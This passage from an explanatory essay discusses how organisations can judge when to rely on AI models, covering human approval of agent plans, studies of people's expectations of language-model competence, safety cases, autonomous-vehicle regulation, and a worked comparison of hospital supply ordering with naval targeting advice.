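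Asking for approval less often may help too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists alternatives to approving every action, such as reviewing a plan before the agent starts and flagging only irreversible steps. Anthropic's users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of the plan rejections will reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans.

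Even a careful reviewer may not improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial in which, as in Goh's earlier one, doctors working with an AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. An organisation that relies on human approval should therefore measure how well it works by planting errors at random and recording how many the reviewers catch. If a system proposes one dangerous action in every 1,000, reviewers who catch 13.6 per cent of the dangerous actions reduce the rate only to about 1 in 1,160.

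### Guessing where a model will succeed

People also decide which tasks to give a model, usually after seeing it succeed at something else. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how they make this inference. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

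A more capable model can be worse to rely on if its abilities form an unexpected pattern. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model does at least as well on every kind of question, but somebody who sees it solve an advanced calculus problem may trust it with a basic one that it can't solve.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict people's judgements and compared the predicted beliefs with the answers of eight models. They scored each belief b, the estimated chance of a right answer, as follows:

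> score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the weight on errors. An α of 99 represents somebody who will use the model only when at least 99 per cent sure that it is right. After rescaling, so that 1 is perfect, the scores included:

| Model | 50% sure | 90% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
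| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models when errors were penalized lightly and the worst when they were penalized very heavily, but the reversal is small. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. For all eight models, people gave those answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on average. The firmer finding is therefore that people were about as confident in strong models' mistakes as in weak models' mistakes. The scores also depend on BERT's predictions of what people would believe after seeing a single answer, while real users see many.

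There seems to be no direct replication with newer models, but related studies mostly agree. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's actual choices. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites one study in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance, and another in which such predictions became less reliable as systems improved.

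An employer can infer a lot from a surgeon's exam results, because people who pass such exams usually have the simpler skills too. That inference is less reliable for a language model, so each important skill needs its own test.

### Safety cases and official rules

A safety case brings this evidence together. The standard definition, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965.

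For an acne system, the claim might be that it prescribes an unsafe cream to fewer than one patient in 1,000. The evidence might be 3,000 cases with no unsafe prescription. The safety case would also need an argument for why future patients will resemble those 3,000, which the rule of three assumes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of evidence, including tests of behaviour, comparisons with people or other systems, expert judgement, and studies of a model's internal workings, such as probes for a world model.

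The most developed official rules are for driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must also test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and keep monitoring vehicles after release. The systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

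No rule this specific governs language models in medicine or war. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people who oversee high-risk systems can override them and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, given how the trained physicians did. The Act also exempts military systems. For those, Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration, endorsed by nearly 60 countries as of October 2024, that urges states to train personnel to reduce automation bias. A provisional UN text on autonomous weapons from May 2025 calls for measures against it "as much as possible", but neither document sets a maximum error rate.

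### Gloves and aircraft

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to reorder gloves, bandages and other ordinary supplies, and a navy wants one to advise captains whether to fire on an approaching aircraft. With invented but plausible numbers, the decisions compare as follows:

| | Hospital supplies | Approaching aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 1,000 a day | 5 a year |
| Cost of a mistake | $50 to return the goods | Possibly hundreds of lives |
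| Highest acceptable error rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Clean trials needed | 300 | 30,000 |
| Time to collect them in real use | Less than a day | 6,000 years |

The hospital can decide whether to rely on the model without knowing whether it has a sound world model. It can run the model alongside its staff for a day and compare their orders. If the model makes no more than four mistakes in 1,000 orders, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. After that, staff can check 50 random orders a day. If the error rate jumped to 10 per cent, the first day's check would almost certainly reveal it, and that day's wrong orders would cost about $5,000 in returned goods. A simple rule can cap the size of each order, and staff can keep control of any supplies that patients can't safely go without. When the developer releases a new version, the hospital can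 repeat the trial.

The navy can get 30,000 trials only from a simulator, and the resulting bound covers only the kinds of encounter that the simulator produces. If 1 per cent of real encounters involve something it leaves out, and the model gets half of those wrong, the error rate is about 1 in 200. A safety case would therefore need evidence that the simulator matches recordings of real encounters, and tests with deceptions devised by people outside the project. Testers would have to change one fact at a time, such as whether the aircraft is climbing or descending, and check that both the model's description of the situation and its advice change correctly. They would also have to plant wrong advice in exercises to measure how often crews with their own radar data reject it under time pressure. Abstention would help less than in the hospital, because a captain who gets no advice still has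 to decide within minutes and may lose the ship by holding fire.

Even this evidence would not establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000, so it would not justify letting the model decide. The navy could still use the model for a narrower daily task, such as matching aircraft on radar to scheduled civilian flights. If ships tracked 300 flights a day and later confirmed what each one was, they would have 30,000 results in 100 days. That record would justify relying on the matches in ordinary traffic, but not if an enemy aircraft began transmitting an airliner's code.
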